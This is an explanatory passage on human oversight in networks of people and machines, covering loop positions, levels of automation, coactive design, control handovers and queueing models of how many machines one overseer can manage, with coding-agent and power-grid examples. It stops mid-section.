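# Human oversight in networks where people and machines share control

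## What human-machine networks are and what oversight is for

A human-machine network is a system in which several people and several machines interact, and their joint results differ from what each would produce alone. Air traffic, electronic markets and robotaxi fleets are examples. Human oversight of such a system means watching for trouble while it runs in order to intervene, and having the power to do so. Anyone with this task is an overseer, whatever their job title.

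*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a shared software project. A developer opens three sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (a program that writes, runs and corrects code on its own). One session builds a feature of the user interface, another fixes a bug on the server, and the third writes tests. When the bug-fixing agent stops to ask a question, the developer answers while the other two carry on. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly use parallel agents, and eight said they usually run three at once.

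A developer's colleagues usually change the same files and run their own agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who work in the same code base without a common plan and may not know of one another's requests.

An actor is any person, organisation or machine whose actions affect others in the system. The developer, the colleagues, the company that owns the code and each agent are all actors. Engen, Pickering and Walland (2016), in *Machine Agency in Human-Machine Networks; Impacts and Trust Implications*, count a machine as an actor simply because it interacts with at least one other actor, without crediting it with intentions of its own. How much influence a machine has depends on what it can do, how freely it can do it and whom it can reach. An agent that can rewrite a function on which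 forty other files rely has far more influence than a temperature sensor, which has very little.

Some of the links between these actors are instructions and messages, but many run through the code. An agent that renames a function affects every colleague whose code calls it, without messaging them. People and automatic checks can control the work at several points. Before work starts, the developer writes the task and decides which files an agent may touch. During the work, an approval gate can make the agent wait for permission before it deletes something. Afterwards, the change goes into a pull request, a proposal to add finished code to the shared version, which a colleague can reject and automatic tests can block.

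Authority, the right to decide or to overrule, differs from the ability to act. The developer has authority over three agents but not over a colleague's. Any of the three may be able to overwrite the colleague's work, though nobody gave it the right to. A lead programmer may have the right to reject any pull request but lack the time to read them.

Engineers call the developer's relationship to the three agents supervisory control, which means that a person sets goals and watches while a machine does the continuous work. The idea comes from research on remotely operated machinery. Long and colleagues apply it to coding agents and split the supervisor's job into coordination (dividing the work and determining which tasks depend on others) and monitoring (spotting errors, stalls and requests for input).

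### What an overseer needs

Definitions of oversight share core elements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) add that oversight is deliberate, meaning that people are assigned and trained to do it, and that organisations often divide it among several people. They consider oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe.

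In the scheme of Gaube and colleagues, the least demanding way for an overseer to reduce harm is handover, where the person takes over once the machine has failed or reached its limits. Error detection is harder because the person must find faulty output that the machine presents as sound. The hardest is what they call synergy, where the person corrects the machine when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right. At best, the pair then outperforms both the person and the machine working alone. In all three, the overseer must understand when to act and have enough control to do it. If an organisation names someone as overseer but provides neither, that person is responsible for harm they have no means to prevent.

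Gaube and colleagues also distinguish a task layer, which contains the machine, its users and their organisation, from an oversight layer, which monitors the task layer and intervenes in it. The oversight layer may have several levels. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual machine-written reports as they appear, a system designer looks for a decline in accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer can demand retraining. Their interventions work on different timescales, and the designer may see a pattern that the radiologist could not see in any single report.

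### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Much writing on oversight describes the human's position relative to a "loop". Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, trace the image to a diagram by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-workers, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor or other actuator, and a longer circuit brings in a human supervisor. The phrase has since taken on other meanings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) finds three lineages: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorises grave actions; and machine learning, where human responses help train the model.

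The positions are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing. With a person in the loop, the machine waits for approval, while with a person on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person intervenes. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the first to a gate and the second to a switch. A person in command sets goals and limits and decides whether and when to use the machine, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explains in its guidance on AI oversight. Others use "over the loop" for much the same role. Usage varies, and *Human Agency and Oversight*, which follows the wording of a 2019 EU expert group, describes a human in the loop as someone able to intervene in every decision, without requiring the machine to wait.

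One person can hold several positions at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm a lane change (a gate) and picks its own route unless the driver objects (a switch). In an emergency it brakes too fast for anyone to step in, but someone may have set the braking thresholds in advance. The developer with three agents similarly holds a different position for each kind of action.

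Each position fails in a different way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest and slowest control, one that becomes rubber-stamping when requests come fast. Watching from on the loop depends on vigilance, which fades. Someone who only reviews totals learns of harm to individuals late. The paper proposes combining the positions according to the stakes, with approval kept for large sums or vulnerable people.

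Whether approval counts as oversight is disputed. Baum and Laux hold that an overseer, in that role, stands outside the chain of decision, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) concludes from this that routine approval provides no oversight. That seems right, but it would be odd to say the same of an approver who reads each request and rejects some. Baum and Laux themselves allow the same person to be both a gate and an overseer, so an approval gate is best seen as a place where oversight can happen.

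Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the "loop" metaphor altogether for systems that make decisions, because they think it confuses being informed with being in control. A friend who keeps someone "in the loop" passes on news and expects no action. The metaphor is also harder to apply to networks because they contain many loops, and a colleague whose code breaks may be outside every loop the developer supervises.

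### What changes when there are many actors

Overseeing one machine is hard, but the job is bounded because most of what matters happens between the operator and the machine. In a network the actors depend on one another, so the overseer of one machine must also account for machines that other people supervise. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had submitted to 2,807 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. In 79.4% of cases, another agent's pull request was open on the same project at the same time. They then took one overlapping pair per project and tried to combine the two changes. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs written by the same product and 41.7% of pairs written by two different products. The two kinds of pair came from different sets of projects, so differences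 between the projects may explain some of the gap.

Several people may also give instructions that conflict. Mediratta and colleagues built 155 test cases from pairs of separate requests about the same code. In a simplified example, one developer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters and another wants the option of descending order. A single line of code can do both, but two agents that each know of only one request may rewrite that line in incompatible ways. In the cases where requests collided like this, one agent (Claude Code running the model Claude Opus 4.8) satisfied both requests 62% of the time when given both. Two agents working in parallel, neither aware of the other, did so 16% of the time. The figure was 54% when the second agent started from the first one's finished work, so lack of skill explains little of the drop. These conflicts were benign because every pair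 of requests had a joint solution. When two instructions cannot both be followed, someone with authority over both has to choose, and a network may contain no such person.

The remaining difference, emergent outcomes, undermines machine-by-machine checking the most. An emergent outcome arises from interaction and cannot be seen in any one actor's behaviour. Xu and colleagues give the example of one change that makes a function require an extra input and another that adds a call to that function in its old form. Each change is correct on its own, but the combined program will not build. In the experiments of Mediratta and colleagues, 58% of the parallel failures on colliding requests were of this kind. Both halves passed their own tests, so an overseer who checked each agent without error would have approved them, but no way of merging them passed the joint tests.

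### Three orders of effect

Software conflicts become visible once someone runs the combined program, but other effects of adding machines to a group are harder to see. *Human-machine social systems* (Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues, 2024) sorts these effects into three orders.

First-order effects arise because machines behave differently from people, even if nobody reacts to their presence. For example, high-frequency trading algorithms, which buy and sell in large volumes at great speed, mostly respond to the same public information in similar ways. Their trades are therefore more correlated than those of human traders, which can set off cascades in a market.

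Second-order effects arise because people treat machines differently from other people, and because machines also interact with each other. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a person or a bot. In this game, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. The researchers told participants, truthfully or falsely, which kind of opponent they had. The bots were better than people at drawing out cooperation, but they lost that advantage when participants knew they were playing against a bot, even though the program was the same.

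Third-order effects extend to how people deal with one another. In a 2023 experiment by Shirado and colleagues (also reported by Yasseri and colleagues), pairs of people remotely steered robotic vehicles and had to work out who would give way. Some had automatic help with braking or steering. The researchers followed the pairs over many rounds and after the help was removed, and found effects on reciprocity that a measure of immediate performance would have missed. Such effects can be welcome. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite experiments in which the presence of algorithmic traders made human traders act more rationally and shrank price bubbles.

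Overseers need different evidence to detect each order of effect. A log of the machine's actions may be enough to detect a first-order effect. A second-order effect shows up only in a record of encounters, and a third-order effect may show up only in interactions between people, which no machine logs.

### From coal mines to networks

The idea that people and machines form one system predates workplace computers. In 1951 Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth, of the Tavistock Institute in London, published a study of English coal miners. New machinery had split up small groups that used to complete a whole cycle of work together, and Trist and Bamforth argued that the outcome depended as much on the social organisation of the work as on the equipment. Research on sociotechnical systems grew out of their study.

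By 2014 the question was about teams that included machines. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter in a US National Academies report on complex decisions in networked systems, discussed a criticism of the view that good teams share one mental picture of the situation. In large, dispersed teams, each member holds only part of the picture, and performance depends on how members connect the parts. The chapter said that machines could take part only if they behaved predictably, had common ground with their teammates and could accept redirection. It also noted that automation tends to fail suddenly under heavy demand, when people need it most, whereas human performance declines gradually.

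A year later, in *Understanding Human-Machine Networks*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2015) named the field and surveyed eight types of network, including crowdsourcing, online markets and mass collaborations such as Wikipedia. They included only networks whose machines transform what passes through them, which ruled out the telephone system. Two of their choices now look dated. They defined the networks by their synergy, the extra benefit of combining people and machines, although interaction can also make the joint result worse. They also simplified the interactions between machines, often treating a group of machines as a single unit. Those interactions became one of the main subjects of the 2024 review that Tsvetkova and Yasseri wrote with new co-authors.

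### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method covers a whole network. Theory supplies distinctions and helps researchers decide what to look for, but it can't show how often it occurs. Mathematical models and simulations can derive collective results that would be hard to observe directly, but these results are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. Experiments can isolate causes, but usually on a small scale. Mediratta and colleagues, for example, were interested in projects with thousands of contributors but tested pairs of agents. Interviews reveal how people understand their work, though the 14 developers in the study by Long and colleagues all belonged to one research organisation and estimated their own habits.

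Records of use show what happens outside the laboratory, but only the parts that a system stores. Xu and colleagues could count only clashes in the text of two changes, so they would have missed a mismatched function call of the kind they describe, and their conflict rates are lower bounds. Accident investigations reconstruct one chain of events in detail, sometimes including interactions that nobody had thought to test. Because they start from failures, they cannot show how often the same arrangement worked. Legal analysis establishes who had a duty or a right to act, but not whether someone in that position could have acted in time. Engineering analysis can trace how a design might lead to an accident before it has harmed anyone, but this does not show how likely the accident is.

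## Ways of dividing control between people and machines

The oldest systematic way to divide work between people and machines is to compare their abilities. In 1951 ten psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what work to leave to people as air traffic control became more automatic. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues), listed six things that people did better than the machines of the day and five that machines did better.

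People were better at detecting faint light or sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts years later, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, calculating and other deductive reasoning, and doing many things at once. Later engineers turned this list into a rule that each task should go to whichever does it better.

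Fitts and colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines would be able to do. Some entries in their list of human and machine strengths are now out of date, since software can recognise faces and infer general rules from large amounts of data. In 1962 Fitts wrote that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make such a list. Critics also noticed that once engineers can describe a human skill precisely enough to compare it with a machine's, they can usually build a machine that has it, so the human column is left with only the skills that nobody can yet describe.

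The rest of their chapter has aged better than the list. Fitts and colleagues thought people were poor monitors because long periods of inactivity make them bored and inattentive. Someone who takes over in an emergency also needs to know the traffic picture at that moment and shortly before. They proposed that machines should, as a rule, monitor people. For example, equipment could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of airspace. Railways had already divided the work this way, with people moving the traffic and mainly automatic equipment preventing collisions.

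Fitts and colleagues also considered how to divide work among people, which most later users of their list ignored. They proposed that, other things being equal, the best-informed person should decide, close to where the information arises. A pilot knows how much fuel is left and whether ice is forming, so the pilot makes decisions about the flight. The ground controller knows the weather and traffic over a wide area, so the controller plans the flow of traffic. Fitts and colleagues admitted that they had very little data on this. Their rule also works only if one person is best informed, whereas in a network each actor may hold a different part of the information a decision requires.

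### Ten levels

Fitts's list assigns a whole task to one side or the other. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were concerned with remotely operated underwater vehicles, where a person and a computer often work on the same task. They described ten levels of automation:

1. The person does the whole job, up to handing it to the computer to carry out.
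2. The computer helps to work out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not carry it out.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did.
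8. The computer does the whole job and tells the person only if asked.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell the person.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to tell the person.

A machine that needs approval before it acts is at level 5, and one that acts unless someone objects is at level 6. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns about the machine's work. The scale therefore combines who chooses the action with who knows about it, although the two can vary separately. It has no place for a machine that needs permission for every action but shows the person little of the information behind its requests.

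*Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) reports that Sheridan later called the scale a rudimentary idea. He had meant it as a way to think about machines and human roles, not as a guideline. Organisations including the US Army used it anyway, though nobody had worked out how to apply it in different settings.

### Four functions and a power grid

A single level of automation also cannot describe a machine that gathers information automatically but leaves every decision to a person. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore split the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting) and gave each its own level. In their procedure, the designer chooses provisional levels and assesses how they would affect the person's workload, awareness, skills and reliance on the machine. The designer then considers the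 machine's reliability and the harm a wrong action could do, and adjusts the levels. Experiments are needed to determine how much a given level helps or harms performance.

The model applies to two machines in an imaginary power grid. In the control room, an AI adviser watches the whole region and recommends switching operations. On each line, a protection relay automatically disconnects the line before it suffers damage.

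| Function | AI adviser | Protection relay |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: collects and filters readings from the whole region | High: measures one line |
| Analysing | High: predicts which lines would overload if another failed | High: compares the reading with a fixed setting |
| Deciding | Medium: recommends one operation | High: disconnects without asking |
| Acting | Low: the operator gives the command | High: opens the circuit |

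These settings look sensible because a relay has to act faster than a person could, while a switching operation has wide consequences and usually leaves time to think.

The next example adds a neighbouring operator, whose grid connects to this one. A line called South carries 560 megawatts, and its relay will disconnect it at 700. The adviser finds that another line, North, is close to its limit and recommends moving 100 megawatts from North to South. That would bring South to 660, so the operator approves. In the same minute, the neighbouring operator relieves one of its own lines with a switching operation that sends 80 megawatts through South. By itself, this would also have been safe, bringing South to 640. Together, the two operations bring South to 740, so the relay disconnects it and its load moves to the remaining lines, including North.

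Nobody misjudged the information they had, and the relay worked as intended. Changing the levels would not have helped much. If the adviser had been free to act without approval, it would have made the same move sooner. If the operator had done the analysis by hand, the calculation would still have left out the neighbour's 80 megawatts. The table has no column for the neighbouring operator because the model describes what a machine does for the person who uses it, and the neighbour is another person with their own machines.

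When there are several controllers, choosing a level of automation for each function leaves other decisions open. The designer must also decide whether each controller's analysis includes the others' plans, and which controller gives way when two actions are safe separately but not together. Someone must also have the right to change the relay's setting, because that setting determines how much room everyone else has to act.

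### Does automation replace part of the work or change it?

In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods argued that both the lists and the levels rest on a false assumption. Both assume that people and computers have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer can move a task from one to the other without changing the rest of the work. In their view, using a computer's strength to cover a human weakness creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones.

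In the grid control room, operators used to learn how the grid behaves by working out overloads by hand. Now they judge the adviser's recommendations instead. This takes a different skill, which includes knowing the conditions in which the adviser's predictions go wrong, and gives operators less practice in working out overloads themselves. The "high" rating in the table reflects the adviser's role in the analysis but not this change in the operator's job.

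Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues made a related criticism in a 2013 essay on myths about autonomous systems. They argued that a machine has no fixed degree of autonomy because its independence depends on the task and the circumstances. A relay, for example, can disconnect a line without help but can do nothing else. They also rejected the idea that more capable machines simply substitute for people or multiply what people can do, since somebody still has to coordinate the work. Tsamados and colleagues add that operators intervene less well as they lose practice and attention, and that their employers may respond by automating still more.

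Defenders of levels reply that engineers cannot build a machine without deciding who does what. Gavan Lintern argued that researchers who abandon this question will have little to offer the engineers. Sheridan complained that nobody had yet defined "cooperation" between people and machines in usable terms. Theories that stress cooperation are also harder to test than a claim that machines outperform people at a particular task. And the older school had noticed that automation changes work. Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951 that pilots who relied too much on the autopilot might lose some of their manual flying skill.

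Both sides have a point. Levels are hard to do without when describing what a machine will do. The grid operator needs to know whether the adviser will act if nobody responds, and "level 6" is a short way to say that it will. But the level is a poor predictor of how the operator will work after a year with the adviser. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens partly met this objection by having designers estimate the effects on people before settling the levels. Their procedure concentrates on the person who uses the machine, though, so it gives designers no particular reason to consider the neighbouring operator, whose work the adviser may also change.

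### Starting from interdependence

Bradshaw and several colleagues, led by Matthew Johnson, developed an alternative called coactive design and described it at length in 2014. Coactive design begins with how the actors depend on one another. A dependency is hard if an actor cannot do a task without help, and soft if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. The analyst breaks the work into small steps and records which actors could perform each one, how well, and what the others could contribute.

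Each dependency leads to three requirements. Observability means that an actor can see what it needs to know about another's state, knowledge and intentions. Predictability means that it can rely on the other's expected actions when planning its own. Directability means that it can influence the other's behaviour, for instance with an order, a warning or a suggestion. The requirements apply in both directions, so an adviser may need to observe the operator as much as the reverse.

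On the imaginary grid, the relay is highly predictable because its setting is fixed. Nobody can direct it in the moment, but an engineer can change the setting beforehand. The adviser is easy to direct because the operator can refuse its recommendations, but these may be hard to predict in unusual weather. The relationship with the neighbour is the worst, because the operator couldn't see the neighbour's switching operation until the power moved. A shared display of planned operations would have shown the clash, and a way to ask the neighbour to wait two minutes would have let the operators avoid it.

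In coding experiments by Mediratta and colleagues, observability made a large difference. Agents handled conflicting requests far better when the second agent could see the first one's finished work. The best-known evidence for coactive design as a method comes from the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which people remotely guided a simulated robot through disaster tasks. Johnson's team used the method to prepare and came first, though it is unclear how much of that result was due to the method rather than the team's skill.

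Oversight requires the power to intervene in what a machine does, as well as the ability to see it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) argues for this distinction between oversight and transparency. It reviewed twelve articles on automation that used the word "oversight" and found that they often used it to mean much the same as "transparency". Because the researchers selected this small set of articles by searching for a word, the review is evidence of how specialists use the term, not of which designs work. The distinction still matters for the two grid operators. If each could see the other's plans but neither could ask for a delay, they would see the overload coming but be unable to prevent it.

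Coactive design takes much more work as a network grows. Four actors have 12 one-way relationships, and checking all three requirements for each takes 36 judgements. With 20 actors, it takes 1,140. Analysts can skip pairs that do not affect each other, but they may not know which pairs those are. For example, the two switching operations on the grid seemed unrelated until both sent power through the same line.

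### Handing control over

Control can also shift between people and machines while the system runs. In a fixed arrangement, the designer decides in advance who does what. In an adaptable one, the person can change the division. In an adaptive one, the system changes it, for instance when it detects that the person is overloaded. In a mixed-initiative one, either side can propose a change, and the two negotiate. Saghafian and colleagues cite work by Barnes, Chen and Jentsch, who recommended all three flexible designs for people working with several machines, arguing that they make delegation easier and reduce mental load.

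Adaptive systems raise the question of whether a machine may take control from a person without permission. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, examined it with a simple model of driving. The car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can either sound a warning or apply the brakes. Let *d* be the probability that the computer recognises the danger, *n* the probability that it correctly notices the driver's inaction, and *r* the probability that the driver responds to a warning. If the computer's two checks fail independently of each other, the chances of preventing the accident are:

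- with a warning, *d × n × r*
- with automatic braking, *d × n*

Since *r* cannot exceed 1, automatic braking is never worse than a warning in a real emergency. For example, if *d* is 0.95, *n* is 0.98 and *r* is 0.8, a warning prevents 74% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%.

False alarms make the choice harder. In the model, the computer mistakes safe situations for dangerous ones equally often in both designs, but an unnecessary warning is an annoyance, while unnecessary braking may cause a rear-end collision. The person harmed may be another driver who never agreed to the arrangement. The formulas also leave out how rare emergencies are. If one moment in 10,000 is dangerous and the computer wrongly detects danger in one safe moment in 1,000, it would brake unnecessarily about ten times for every time it braked correctly.

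Inagaki and Sheridan also consider a driver who starts to change lanes as a faster car approaches from behind. The computer can warn the driver, make the steering wheel stiffer so the driver has to push harder (soft protection), or ignore the driver's steering (hard protection). Hard protection is the most effective if the computer is right. But in simulator experiments by Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, drivers who readily accepted automatic braking did not fully accept hard protection, even though the computer made no errors. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people more easily accept a machine that does what they failed to do than one that prevents them from doing what they want. They see soft protection as a compromise because the machine can act first and the driver can still overrule it.

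Handing control back to a person takes time. Saghafian and colleagues cite a review of automated driving in which drivers often needed about 27 seconds to recover from another task before taking over. Confusion over who has control during a handover can also leave nobody in control, or leave the person and the machine working against each other. HAVEit, a European research project on automated cars, dealt with this by having the automation keep control until there were clear signs that the driver had taken over, such as force on the steering wheel or a pedal. If the driver did not respond, the car brought itself to a safe stop.

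A handover between two parties needs one confirmation. With more controllers, a handover can go wrong in more ways, and a person may receive incompatible instructions from two of them, as pilots have from a ground controller and an onboard collision-avoidance system. Confirming a handover between a driver and a car does not settle which of two other controllers the driver should obey.

### Matching ability, authority, control and responsibility

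Handing over control is only safe if the actor who receives it can use it. In their 2012 work on automated vehicles, Frank Flemisch and colleagues proposed that ability, authority, control and responsibility should match. Nobody should have authority to do what they are unable to do, or responsibility for what they have neither the ability nor the authority to control. Ability includes skill and resources such as time and information. Flemisch and colleagues also separated the authority to control something from the authority to change who controls it. For example, a car's automation might have the authority to steer but only be allowed to suggest that the driver take over.

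The most obvious mismatch is a machine that does all the work while a person keeps all the responsibility. Designers sometimes accept a mismatch on purpose. In the emergency-braking system that Flemisch and colleagues described, the driver kept the right to override the brakes, even though a driver in that situation would react too slowly to use it well. The designers left the override in because the law at the time required that drivers could always override the automation.

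*Holistic bow-tie model of meaningful human control over effective systems* (Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, 2024) extends the analysis to several people and machines acting together. Control may be shared, with two actors influencing the same thing at once, or traded, with one taking over from the other. The paper defines control as enough influence to bring a situation into a preferred state or keep it there. If others influence the situation too strongly, an actor still has influence but can no longer be said to have control.

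By this definition, neither grid operator controlled the flow through South. Each influenced it without knowing about the other's influence. Yet each satisfied the matching principle within their own grid, because they had the skill, equipment and right to perform their switching operation. The mismatch lay in the combined flow, which nobody had the ability and authority to keep below 700 megawatts. In a network, the principle therefore has to cover joint results as well as individual actors. An organisation that checks only whether each overseer's powers match their duties can miss a danger that no overseer is responsible for.

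### Supervision or teaming

Most of these schemes assume that a person supervises and a machine does the work. Tsamados and colleagues, whose examples come mainly from defence, compare this with teaming, in which people and machines work as partners and divide tasks as they go. They identify four weaknesses in supervision. Supervisors lose situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. A fixed division of tasks fails when circumstances change. People trust a machine too much after it has performed well for a while. Supervision also tends to focus on whether the machine performs its task and neglect whether its actions are lawful and socially acceptable.

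The difficulties grow with foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI assistants and agents. These systems can process information faster than a person can follow, and they often fail to detect when a task is beyond their abilities. Because the same request can produce different results, the supervisor may not know what abnormal behaviour looks like. Tsamados and colleagues conclude that stepping in when something goes wrong, which they call negative control, is no longer enough. They favour positive control, in which the person contributes to the system's behaviour throughout.

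They set four requirements for teaming to provide such control. Team members need a shared picture of the task and of one another's roles and limits. They must be able to tell one another when something changes, including when a machine malfunctions or a person is struggling. They must be able to commit to an action so that others can rely on it. They also need conventions, agreed in advance or developed by working together. On the grid, if either operator had committed to leaving the flow through South alone for five minutes, the other could have acted safely.

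The evidence for teaming is weaker than the argument for it. Tsamados and colleagues cite a review of 76 experiments, which found that researchers had mainly used laboratory simulations and games. They also concede that research on teaming has mostly aimed at better performance and lacks clear measures of whether a team behaves lawfully. Some researchers have begun to measure human control. In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues studied how a team's design affects that control when AI assists with triage in a pandemic.

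A more basic worry is that teaming blurs who decides. Tsamados and colleagues use the word only for arrangements in which roles shift during the work and the result comes from collaboration. Suppose the grid adviser proposes an operation and the operator amends it. The adviser then revises the plan and carries it out after thirty seconds of silence, which by now counts as consent between them. The pair could satisfy all four requirements, and still nobody could say afterwards whether the operator approved the final plan. Unspoken rules, which Tsamados and colleagues count among the things that good teams develop, may make this worse, because an investigator, or a colleague who joins halfway through, has no access to them.

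Supervision may be clear formally but not in practice. An operator who approves every recommendation but has no time to read them is no more the author of those decisions than a member of a loosely organised team would be. The case against relying on supervision alone is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't follow that authority should shift along with the tasks. Two pilots share the work of a flight and swap the controls with a spoken handover, but the captain has the final say throughout. A person and an AI agent could work in the same way, with tasks that move freely between them, a named person who decides, and a record of each transfer.

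This solution is harder to apply between organisations, such as two grid operators, because neither has authority over the other. They can agree in advance on who gives way, or accept a third party with authority over both. In North American grids, this third party is the reliability coordinator, which monitors a region that may contain several operators and can order any of them to act.

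## How many machines one person can oversee

When one person oversees several machines, attending to one leaves the others unwatched. Mathematical models can estimate how many machines a person can oversee, but the simplest models overestimate the number.

### Fan-out

Fan-out is the number of machines one person can keep working. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine performs acceptably after the person turns to something else. Interaction time (IT) is how long the person then needs to bring it back to an acceptable level. Fan-out (FO) is

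FO = NT / IT + 1

The 1 stands for the machine that currently has the person's attention. If a machine runs alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, fan-out is 10. The overseer gives each machine its minute in turn and returns to the first just as it stops.

This is a theoretical limit, and a higher neglect time does not always help. A robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises although it gets less done. Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it and deciding what it should do, as well as giving the command. Olsen and Goodrich thought that finding out what has happened was probably the biggest limit on fan-out, and that it takes more effort as the number of robots grows. If each additional machine lengthened every interaction by 6 seconds, fan-out in the example would drop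 from 10 to 6.7.

Neglect time also depends on what the person believes about the machine. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work alone from how long the person thinks it can. An overseer who spends a minute checking each machine after every 4 minutes of work has a fan-out of 5, even if the machines could have run for 9 minutes unattended. In the study, the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots people could manage.

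### Random timing

A fan-out of 10 requires the machines to ask for help in turn, but real machines ask at irregular times, so some have to wait. Engineers have long studied this problem in factories, where one worker repairs several machines. *Machine-repairmen problem*, a chapter of lecture notes from Eindhoven University of Technology, gives the solution for exponential timing. This means that a machine's chance of stopping in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already run, and likewise for the time it takes to deal with a request. The symbols are:

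- *c*, the number of machines (here 10)
- λ, the rate at which a running machine stops (1/9 per minute)
- μ, the rate at which a busy overseer deals with requests (1 per minute)
- P(*k*), the proportion of time in which exactly *k* machines are running

In the long run, the number of running machines rises from *k* − 1 to *k* as often as it falls from *k* to *k* − 1. It rises when the overseer finishes a request, at rate μ. It falls when any of the *k* running machines stops, at rate *k*λ. Therefore

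μ × P(*k* − 1) = *k*λ × P(*k*)

Applying this step by step from *k* = 1 gives

P(*k*) = P(0) × (μ/λ)ᵏ / *k*! = P(0) × 9ᵏ / *k*!

where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. The proportions from P(0) to P(10) must add up to 1, so P(0) is 1/5,721 and P(10) is 0.168. The overseer is idle only when all ten machines are running, and is therefore busy 83.2% of the time.

The overseer handles one request a minute when busy and averages 0.832 requests a minute overall. Machines must stop as often as they restart, and each running machine stops once every 9 minutes, so an average of 0.832 × 9 = 7.49 machines are running. The other 2.51 are waiting or getting help. By Little's law, the average number of items in a system equals their arrival rate multiplied by the average time each spends there. A request therefore takes an average of 2.51 / 0.832 = 3.02 minutes from stop to restart,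 including one minute of the overseer's attention.

The same calculation for other numbers of machines gives:

| Machines | Overseer busy | Machines running on average | Minutes from stop to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 4.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 64% | 5.7 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 83% | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 98% | 8.8 | 6.3 |

Going from ten machines to fifteen adds only 1.3 running machines and doubles the delay. The average number running can never exceed 9, however many machines there are, because the overseer restarts at most one a minute. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the limit in this example is seven machines.

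The figures hold for any pattern of running times with the same average, but they depend on how much the handling times vary. If most requests take seconds and a few take ten minutes, long queues form behind the slow ones and the average delay is longer than in the table.

### When every machine asks at once

Overseers can shorten queues by sharing their machines. In an example from the Eindhoven notes, ten repairers look after 60 machines. If each repairer is assigned six machines, an average of 35.3 are running. If all ten share all 60, the average is 39.7, because nobody sits idle while a colleague has a queue. But sharing also means that people more often deal with a machine they have not been following, which takes longer.

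All these figures apply to machines that stop independently of one another. Suppose instead that the ten machines in the first example depend on one online service, and it fails. All ten need help at once, and at one minute each, the last is running again after 10 minutes. If they stopped independently, all ten would be stopped at the same time for only about one minute in four days.

A manager who plans staffing from averages would hardly notice a failure that stops all of an operator's machines at once. Ten machines running around the clock make about 36,000 requests a month. One shared failure a month adds ten more, or 0.03%, which is too few to justify hiring anyone. Sharing the machines among colleagues does not help much, because the same failure may stop the colleagues' machines too. A city-wide power cut could stop a whole robotaxi fleet, and a faulty update could stop any group of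 machines that run the same software.

To prepare for a shared failure, an organisation has to work out how many machines one cause could stop and how long a stopped machine can safely wait. If 100 machines could stop together, and each needs a minute of attention within 5 minutes, the organisation needs 20 overseers. A fan-out calculation would give only ten. The organisation could also make waiting safer or reduce the number of requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the system must slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Pausing is easy enough for coding agents, but a car stopped in a junction cannot wait as safely as an unfinished program.

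### Trouble that nobody notices

In the queue model the overseer always knows when a machine needs help. Cummings and Mitchell dropped this assumption and added two kinds of waiting to the fan-out formula:

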